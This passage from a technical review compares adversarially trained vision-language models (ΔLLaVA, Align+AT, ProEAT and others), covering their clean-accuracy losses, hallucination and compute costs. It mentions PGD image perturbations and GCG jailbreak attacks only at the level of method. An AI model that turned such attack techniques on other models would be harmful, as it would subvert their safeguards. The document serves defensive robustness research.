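Against the stronger baseline, ΔLLaVA loses 0.7 points on VQAv2 and 1.0 on TextVQA instead of gaining 3.3 and 5.7. Δ²LLaVA⁴ loses 2.5 and 1.6 points, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ loses 7.2 on each. The description "little-to-no cost" is fair for ΔLLaVA, somewhat understates the losses for Δ²LLaVA⁴, and is wrong for Δ²LLaVA⁸, which had the best results against targeted attacks. The second evaluation didn't include captioning, so the encoder could also reduce COCO and Flickr30k scores by more than the first table suggests.

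In tests of the encoders alone, the loss of accuracy on clean images depended heavily on the kind of image. ΔCLIP recognised car models better than CLIP did, at 91.7% against 79.4%. But it scored 37.8% against CLIP's 61.4% on EuroSAT's satellite images, and 46.1% against 77.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. The team attribute the ImageNet-A gap to CLIP's private training data. This is plausible, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder trained on public data, scored only 46.5% on the same set. But OpenCLIP scored 62.3% on EuroSAT, so private data doesn't explain the loss there. ΔLLaVA's good COCO score may therefore not carry over to satellite images.

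### A comparison at equal encoder size

ΔCLIP is larger than CLIP, which makes its losses in captioning and question answering look smaller. The comparison by Malik and colleagues avoids this problem because Align's encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP.

| Model | Average caption score | Average accuracy on questions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 100.3 | 54.5% | 42.9% |
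| LLaVA with FARE | 87.6 | 48.5% | 31.0% |
| Align | 96.1 | 51.9% | 39.0% |
| Align+AT | 92.1 (88.8 recalculated) | 49.4% | 36.3% |

The encoder lowered captioning scores by 4.2 CIDEr points and question-answering scores by 2.7 percentage points. Adversarial tuning then lowered question-answering scores by another 2.4 percentage points and, according to the team, captioning scores by another 4.0 CIDEr points.

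Align+AT's average clean captioning score, given as 92.1 in both the main text and the appendix, appears to be wrong. The appendix lists clean scores of 112.79 on COCO and 64.82 on Flickr30k, which average 88.81. A single mistyped digit in one of these scores couldn't explain the difference, because their sum would have to be 6.61 higher. Align's clean average and Align+AT's three averages under attack are correct. For the variant with perturbed images in both training stages, the appendix gives an average of 89.27, but its scores of 108.75 and 65.78 average 87.27.

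If the scores for the individual datasets are right, adversarial tuning lowered captioning scores on clean images by 7.3 CIDEr points, nearly twice the published figure, and Malik's team understated the loss by calling it minimal. Align+AT would also lose 7.6 points to APGD at 4/255, not the 10.9 that the published average implies. Its robust scores would not change.

Even the published loss of 4.0 points is larger than Δ²LLaVA⁴'s average loss of 2.8, although both teams trained with three PGD steps at 4/255. On VQAv2, Align+AT lost 4.7 points and Δ²LLaVA⁴ lost 1.0. One possible reason is that Wang's team let the encoder adapt during tuning. When Malik's team did this, clean performance was slightly higher than with a frozen encoder, but robustness under strong attack fell sharply. Chance may also contribute, because Malik's clean scores come from 500 images per dataset, and the loss of 2.4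 points across the four question datasets is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Why models lose the ability to read

Encoder-only methods lower scores most on TextVQA, which asks about text in images. In the first of Wang's evaluations, replacing CLIP with FARE cut LLaVA's score by 7% on VQAv2, 12% on COCO and 29% on TextVQA (from 37.0% to 26.2%). TeCoA cut the TextVQA score by 47%. Low resolution isn't the main cause, because Malik's FARE encoder took larger images and still lost 28%.

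Small differences in thin strokes distinguish an "e" from a "c". The low-pass filter in FARE's first layer presumably blurs small letters along with adversarial noise, but Nie and colleagues measured its effect on photographs of objects and flowers, not lettering.

Because of how answers are scored, a small loss of sharpness can greatly lower question-answering scores. A caption can still get most of its points if the model mistakes a terrier for a spaniel, but an answer with one wrong letter usually gets none. If a model read each letter independently with 98% accuracy, it would get an eight-letter word right 85% of the time. At 93% accuracy per letter, that would fall to 56%.

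Training on ImageNet also does little to make FARE and TeCoA preserve information about writing in images. Nie's team found signs of overfitting to ImageNet in their layer-replacement experiment. As they put more of FARE's layers into CLIP, both clean and robust accuracy gradually fell on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs. They conclude that the deeper layers, which interpret what the early ones detect, had become too specialised in ImageNet.

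The training data probably affects how well a model reads text in images more than the encoder's filtering of small perturbations does. LLaVA reads almost as well with the web-trained AdvXLCLIP-H as with CLIP, but much worse with AdvXL-H, which was trained further on ImageNet. An encoder can therefore resist small perturbations and still support reading if it is trained on data that requires reading.

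### Object hallucination and other benchmarks

A VLM hallucinates when it describes something that isn't in the image. POPE tests for this with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" and scores the answers with F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of objects the model correctly reports, FP is the number it invents, and FN is the number it misses. The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 66.7%.

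The two studies disagree about the effect of adversarial tuning. Wang and colleagues found a small loss, from 84.8% for ΔLLaVA to 84.2% for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 83.0% for Δ²LLaVA⁸. Malik and colleagues found a small gain, from 83.4% for Align to 84.8% for Align+AT, and concluded that robust training improves the link between words and images. The ordinary LLaVA, at 85.9% and 86.4%, scored higher than every robust model in both studies. Differences of one or two points between single training runs could easily be chance. The loss from FARE is much clearer, since FARE scored about 77% to 78% in both studies.

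A fall in F1 doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, because F1 also falls when a model misses objects. On a test with 50 questions about objects that are present and 50 about objects that are absent, a model that finds 45 objects and invents 10 would score 85.7%, while one that finds 38 and invents 2 would score 84.4%. In one of Wang's own examples of hallucination, the TeCoA and FARE models overlook two traffic lights in a photograph. The team suspect that low image resolution caused this error. Separate counts of invented and missed objects would show which kind of error robust training produces.

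Wang's team also tested general visual skills. MME has two yes-or-no questions per image and a maximum perception score of 2,000. GQA tests reasoning about objects and their relations, VizWiz contains questions from blind people about their own photographs, and ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | MME | GQA | VizWiz | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 1,511 | 62.0% | 54.1% | 69.6% |
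| LLaVA with FARE | 1,293 | 56.1% | 55.4% | 67.6% |
| ΔLLaVA | 1,442 | 61.8% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 1,399 | 59.8% | 53.9% | 67.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 1,326 | 57.1% | 53.8% | 67.0% |

On MME, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scored 12% lower than the ordinary LLaVA. This understates the loss, because random guessing would earn about 750 points. Counting only points above that level, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scored 24% lower.

On VizWiz, the TeCoA model scored highest of all, at 55.7%, although its encoder is the worst for most other tasks. Many VizWiz photographs are too blurred or badly framed to answer the question, so the correct reply is "unanswerable". A model that extracts less information from images may give that reply more often, which would raise its score. ScienceQA scores change little, perhaps because a model can answer many of the questions from the text alone.

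### What refusal training does to ordinary answers

Lu and colleagues report that ProEAT lowers clean accuracy by only 1% on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about images.

| Model | No defence | Robust encoder | PAT | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% | 50.8% | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| Bunny-1.0-4B | 55.4% | 50.1% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 65.0% | 58.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |

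ProEAT's average loss is small, at 0.3 percentage points, but it combines a gain of 3.2 points on LLaVA with a loss of 3.5 on mPLUG-Owl2. The gain could be real, because ProEAT also trains on ordinary questions and answers, which is some extra instruction tuning. But it could just as plausibly be due to chance. The common version of LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions, so the standard error of a difference could be as large as nine points.

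The results for PAT are another reason for caution. PAT puts an optimised piece of text before the user's prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have improved LLaVA's vision, yet LLaVA's score on LLaVA-Bench rose by 6.2 points. GPT-4 normally grades each reply in this benchmark against a reference answer, and the added text may have changed the style of the replies in a way that raised their grades.

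LLaVA-Bench can reveal a serious collapse, such as a model refusing most ordinary questions. It can't reliably detect a three-point loss, and it doesn't measure caption quality or reading separately. Testing ProEAT on the datasets that Wang's and Malik's teams used would show whether refusal training reduces captioning and question-answering performance less than training with correct answers does.

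### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals y in 95% of examples, and each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

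A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 changes the mean to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same attack can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than that of the weak-feature average.

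Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit for this problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier has clean error δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the exact probabilities.

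Photographs differ from this problem because people can still describe them correctly after a change of 4/255, so an accurate and robust way of describing most photographs must exist. The limit is more relevant to faint lettering and other details that an attack can erase within the budget. For everything else, the observed losses may come from the model, the data or the training method.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues offered a way to manage the trade-off in 2019 with a method called TRADES. They split the error under attack into two parts:

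$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong, and the boundary error is the share it gets right until an attack changes the answer. On VQAv2 at 8/255, ΔLLaVA's total error of 58.9% consists of 25.2 points of natural error and 33.7 of boundary error. Δ²LLaVA⁸'s total of 47.6% consists of 30.5 and 17.1 points, so adversarial tuning raised natural error by 5.3 points and lowered boundary error by 16.6. The split is approximate because the clean and attacked scores come from different numbers of questions.

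TRADES trains on both parts and lets the developer set the balance. For a VLM the objective could be

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, p, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, p)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta, p)\big)\Big]$$

where D measures how far the attack changes the model's token probabilities and β sets how much that change matters. Neither Wang's team nor Malik's team included a separate term for clean images in adversarial instruction tuning. Adding one might recover some of the lost performance, at the price of some robustness.

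If adversarial tuning loses L points on clean images and gains G on attacked ones, it raises the average score only when the share of attacked images exceeds L/(L + G). For Δ²LLaVA⁸ and attacks at 8/255, this threshold is 32% on VQAv2, 70% on COCO and 97% on Flickr30k. For Δ²LLaVA⁴ and attacks at 4/255, it is 16%, 45% and 65%. Few services would see that many attacks. A developer might still accept the loss on clean images, because output chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary captioning mistake.

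### Can more data and larger models remove the cost?

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect more data to help. They described a classification problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. A shortage of data can therefore look like an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

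The encoder results fit this explanation. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE, fine-tuned on ImageNet, lowered LLaVA's average clean caption score by 12.8 points. AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on web-scale data, lowered it by 4.2 points, and the larger AdvXLCLIP-H lowered it by 0.3. A larger encoder alone doesn't prevent the loss, because the even larger AdvXL-G, which had the extra ImageNet training, lowered the score by 14.6 points.

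Nie and colleagues reduced the loss of clean accuracy without web-scale training. Their method, R-Adapt, leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the input slightly and replaces the output of the first attention block with a fixed pattern. The version that learns this pattern from data needs about 2,000 images, compared with FARE's 1.28 million. Across 16 classification benchmarks, they report clean accuracy 10.8 points higher than FARE's and robust accuracy 4.4 points higher. Much of FARE's loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from changing the deeper layers, which robustness doesn't require. In their layer-replacement experiment on ImageNet, however, replacing the early layers raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

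However, more data also improves ordinary encoders. AdvXLCLIP-H nearly matches a smaller CLIP trained on 400 million images, but an ordinary encoder of the same size, trained on the same data, might beat both, and only a comparison with that encoder would measure the performance lost to robustness itself.

Δ²LLaVA⁸ also performs worse at captioning and question answering after adversarial tuning, despite its better encoder. The tuning uses LLaVA's instruction data, which has fewer than a million examples, so it may suffer from the same data shortage as FARE. Neither team has tried adversarial tuning on a much larger instruction set.

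## What the training costs in compute

Adversarial tuning on a much larger instruction set would take a lot of compute, because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole model. Counting these passes gives a fair estimate of the extra compute.

### How many passes does each example need?

Let one forward pass cost 1 unit of computation. Backpropagation does two jobs, each about as expensive as a forward pass. It sends the gradient back through the layers to the inputs, and it computes the gradient for every weight. An ordinary update of all the weights therefore costs 3 units. A PGD step costs only 2, because the attack holds the weights fixed. With K steps and then one update on the finished image, training costs

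$$\frac{2K+3}{3} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}$$

times as much as ordinary training.

With LoRA, the weight gradients take very little compute, so an ordinary update takes about 2 units and the factor becomes (2K + 2)/2, or K + 1.

| | No attack | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per example, all weights trained | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 23 |
| Multiple of ordinary training | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
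| Units per example, LoRA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| Multiple of ordinary LoRA training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

LoRA slightly reduces the total compute for adversarial training but increases it relative to ordinary training. It cuts the compute for an ordinary update by a third but doesn't reduce the compute for the attack, so with three attack steps it saves only a ninth of the total.

Wang and colleagues write that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute. When all the weights are trained, the formula gives factors of 5 to 10 for roughly 6 to 13 attack steps, a range that includes the seven or ten steps researchers have often used to train image classifiers. The team's own runs used two to five steps, so they should have needed less than 5 times the compute, except for the LoRA run with five steps, for which the formula gives a factor of six.

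### The memory that a frozen encoder needs

Ordinary LLaVA tuning runs the frozen encoder forwards but never backpropagates through it. An attack has to run the encoder forwards and backwards at every step, because it changes the image each time and needs the gradient for the pixels. This adds little compute, because LLaVA's encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and its language model about 6.7 billion. A pass through the encoder takes roughly 3% as much compute as a pass through the language model.

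Memory is the bigger problem. Backpropagating through a layer requires the values that the layer computed in the forward pass. Ordinary tuning can discard the encoder's values immediately, but an attack has to keep them for all 24 layers until backpropagation reaches them. A common rule of thumb for transformers is 34 bytes per token for each unit of width in each layer, which comes to about 480 megabytes per image, or nearly 8 gigabytes for a batch of 16. Extra PGD steps don't increase peak memory use, because each step frees its memory before the next one starts.

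Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the other values when needed. The encoder then needs less than 30 megabytes per image, plus working space for one layer at a time. This adds roughly one forward pass for every backward pass. If the whole model uses checkpointing, a PGD step takes 3 units of compute and an ordinary full update takes 4, so the factors for three and five steps rise to 3.25 and 4.75. With LoRA they stay at 4 and 6.

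### Hardware and training times

Wang's team trained Δ²LLaVA⁸ in about 1.5 days on four machines with eight Nvidia A5000 cards each, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. The A5000 is a workstation card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The language model's weights alone take about 13 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and training all of them with the usual optimiser would need more than another 90 gigabytes, spread across the cards. LoRA's main benefit here is avoiding nearly all of that extra memory, rather than speeding up training.

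The team does not report a training time for Δ²LLaVA⁴. Training with three attack steps should take two thirds as much computation as training with five, or about 770 GPU-hours on the same cards. Align+AT should take about the same amount, but Malik and colleagues do not give hardware or training times in the paper's main text. They cite the extra computation as a reason not to also use perturbed images in the projector's training stage. Three attack steps would make that stage take about four times as much computation.

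For ProEAT, Lu and colleagues mention "one or multiple" Nvidia A800 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They show training time only as bubble sizes in a chart, without giving hours, and say the overhead is comparable to that of existing methods.

ProEAT's text attack may take more compute than its pixel attack. It uses 20 iterations of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that replaces one token at a time. Standard GCG tries 512 candidate replacements per iteration, each with its own forward pass, so 20 iterations would need about 10,000 passes per question, while ten PGD steps take 20 units of compute. Lu's team don't say how many candidates they tried, but their claim about overhead suggests far fewer than 512.

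### How much of the cost is the encoder?

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a "TPU v4-512 pod", a cluster of Google's AI processors. Wang and colleagues don't say whether 512 is the number of chips or cores. In Google's naming for this generation, it is the number of cores, and each chip has two, so the pod would have 256 chips and the run would have taken about 43,000 chip-hours. If they meant 512 chips, the total would be about 86,000 chip-hours.

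At peak 16-bit speed, a TPU v4 chip is about two and a half times as fast as an A5000. On that basis, training the encoder took about 90 times as much compute as the instruction tuning of Δ²LLaVA⁸. This comparison depends on how efficiently each training run used its hardware, so a count of the arithmetic operations would be a useful check.

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. The estimates below assume 665,000 instruction examples, the size of LLaVA-1.5's dataset, with an average of 800 tokens each, including 576 image tokens. They exclude the text side of ΔCLIP's training.

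| Training run | PGD steps | Examples processed | Estimated operations (×10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE encoder, 224 × 224 pixels | 10 | 2.6 million | 1 |
| LLaVA instruction tuning, LoRA | None | 665,000 | 1.5 |
| Align+AT instruction tuning | 3 | 665,000 | 6 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ instruction tuning | 5 | 665,000 | 9 |
| ΔCLIP encoder | 2 to 4 | 5.76 billion | 540 |

By this count, training the encoder took about 60 times as much compute as the tuning. Either way, instruction tuning accounts for less than 2% of the total. ΔCLIP may have taken more compute than this, because the team first trained its text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, and the week may not include that run.

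A developer has to train the encoder only once. If ten VLMs shared ΔCLIP, each one's share of the encoder's training compute would be about six times the compute used for its own adversarial tuning. Malik's team didn't have to train an encoder because theirs was already public. This is the main reason an academic group has enough compute for end-to-end adversarial training. The trained VLM takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one with the same architecture.

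### Starting with small images

ΔCLIP reduced its training computation by processing most samples at low resolution with fewer attack steps. The first stage used 64 patches and two attack steps, compared with 576 and four in the last stage, so each example took about one fourteenth of the computation. The first stage therefore processed 89% of the samples with about 54% of the image encoder's computation. Training on all 5.76 billion samples at full size with four steps would have taken about eight and a half times as much computation, or two months instead of a week.

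An encoder trained mostly on small images may learn little about fine detail, such as lettering. ΔCLIP seems to have avoided this, since ΔLLaVA scored within about a point of the ordinary LLaVA on TextVQA in the fairer of the two comparisons. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a version at full resolution throughout, so it's unknown how much performance ΔCLIP lost by starting with small images.

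### Making the attack skip the language model

The language model accounts for nearly all the compute in an attack step. Ten PGD steps through the encoder alone take about a third as much compute as one step through the whole VLM. FARE attacks only the encoder, and the attack in ProEAT's first stage stops at the projector, so neither attack runs the language model.

Training only the projector doesn't save much compute by itself. If the loss still depends on the answer text, the gradient has to pass back through the whole language model to reach the projector, even though the language model's weights don't change.

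As before, an attack on features may fail to find the images that damage the answer most. The projector stage, which takes little compute, seems to have contributed little to ProEAT. On the smaller Bunny model, Lu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 9% without it and 7% with it, on attacks that contain no computed noise.

A developer could compute the perturbations on the encoder alone, then tune the whole VLM on the resulting images with the correct answers. With ten attack steps and LoRA, this would take only about a third more compute than ordinary tuning. It would not count as end-to-end training, and neither direct study of adversarial instruction tuning compared it with the full method. If it gave most of the robustness of Align+AT, the extra compute for attacking the whole VLM would be hard to justify.

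### Training with a small language model

AdPO reduces compute in another way, by training the encoder inside a small VLM before moving it into LLaVA-1.5-7B. Liu and colleagues say its efficiency is comparable to that of earlier methods. Their comparison rates AdPO's speed as "medium" and FARE's as "fast", but gives no GPU-hours.

For each image, AdPO runs ten attack steps on the encoder, generates two descriptions, and evaluates three image-text pairs with the current model and two with the frozen copy. This takes roughly twice the computation of FARE. Using a 7-billion-parameter language model in the same procedure would multiply that by about five.

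The encoder might adapt too closely to the small language model and work less well with a larger one. An ablation by Liu's team suggests this can happen. When they updated the whole small VLM instead of just its encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 52.3% to 50.4% under attack and from 73.6% to 72.3% on clean images. They attribute the drops to poorer transfer. The drop under attack is small enough to be noise, but the explanation is plausible because an encoder and a language model that learn together can come to depend on each other.

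A developer could still add adversarial instruction tuning after moving the encoder into the larger model.

### Reusing gradients

In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of the extra passes. One backward pass can produce gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so their method updates both at once. It repeats this several times on each batch and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. An image classifier that would normally train for 90 passes through the dataset might instead make about 11, repeating each batch eight times.

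LLaVA's instruction tuning normally goes through its data only once, so a developer can't reduce the number of passes to make up for repeating each batch. Repeating every batch four times would take 12 units of compute per example when all the weights are trained, compared with 9 for three PGD steps and an update. With LoRA, both would take 8. Repeating batches would save compute only if the developer used fewer examples, and the model would then see less variety. The perturbation is also always slightly out of date, because the weights and pixels change at the same time.

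Stopping early is a simpler way to save compute. On Bunny, ProEAT's average attack success rate was 5.6% after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and 0.2% after two. A third epoch left the rate unchanged, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 52.7% to 51.3%. That drop is well within the noise for such a small test, but the third epoch used more compute with no measurable benefit.

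### One attack step and catastrophic overfitting

With LoRA, going from three PGD steps to one halves the compute needed for training. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020) that one step can be enough for image classifiers if the attack starts from a random point in the budget. They also showed catastrophic overfitting, in which a classifier's accuracy under a PGD attack could fall to almost zero within a single epoch while its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training kept rising.

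The failure occurs when the loss starts to curve sharply within the perturbation budget. A single large step then leads to a harmless image, even though harmful ones exist elsewhere within the budget. Because the training loss is low, training doesn't correct the problem. An attack with several small steps can follow the curve and find the harmful images.

The one-step version of Align+AT showed no such collapse. It did slightly better than Align under APGD-Ensemble, which would have exposed a collapse. This is reassuring, but the result comes from one model, and two of Malik and colleagues' choices probably made collapse less likely. They kept an already robust encoder frozen, so it couldn't change how its features respond to the pixels. They also trained with a budget of 4/255, and in classifiers collapse is more common with larger budgets.

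Lu and colleagues also trained a LLaVA with one-step attacks, but they tested it on images without adversarial noise, so their tests couldn't reveal catastrophic overfitting. Neither study shows whether one step is safe when the encoder is also being trained.

As a precaution, Wong and his co-authors suggested running a PGD attack on a small batch during training and stopping if accuracy suddenly falls. For LLaVA, a developer could attack 64 images with 20 steps after every 200 updates. With a batch size of 128, one pass through the instruction data takes about 5,200 updates, so there would be 26 checks. The checks would add about 2.5% to the compute needed for one-step training.

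### Testing can cost as much as training

Strong tests use far more attack steps than training does. Malik's team ran 10,000 steps on each of 25 images with three target captions, for a total of 750,000 steps, or 1.5 million units, for one model at one budget. Ordinary LoRA tuning on 665,000 examples takes about 1.3 million units. A single targeted test therefore needs roughly as much computation as the tuning, which helps explain why the published tests use so few images.

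Untargeted tests also take a lot of compute. A 100-step attack on 500 images with five reference captions each could take 500,000 units per dataset. The usual procedure saves much of this by dropping images whose scores have fallen below a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 10 for COCO, 2 for Flickr30k and zero for questions. Robust models therefore take more compute to test than fragile ones, so the computing budget should include the evaluation from the start.

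### An estimate for a larger model

No one has published the cost of end-to-end adversarial training on a large current VLM, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Suppose a developer uses LoRA to tune a 32-billion-parameter language model on five million examples of 2,000 tokens each, and a suitable robust encoder already exists. Suppose also that each Nvidia H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, and rents for $3 an hour.

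| Training | Estimated GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 900 | $2,700 |
| Adversarial tuning, 3 steps | 3,600 | $11,000 |
| Adversarial tuning, 5 steps | 5,300 | $16,000 |

The real cost could easily be twice as high. By the same count, Δ²LLaVA⁸'s run reached only about 20% of its cards' peak speed. Even doubled, these sums are small for a company that trains its own models. If the company also had to train a robust encoder on the scale of ΔCLIP, that would add about as much as the three-step tuning costs.

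Adversarial training takes much more compute if developers use perturbed images throughout a VLM's training and not just in its final stage. Suppose they train all of the same model's weights on four trillion tokens of images and text, about the amount Alibaba's Qwen team reported for Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary training would take about 530,000 GPU-hours. Three attack steps on every example would add more than a million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $3.2 million. This is an upper estimate, because examples without images need no pixel attack.
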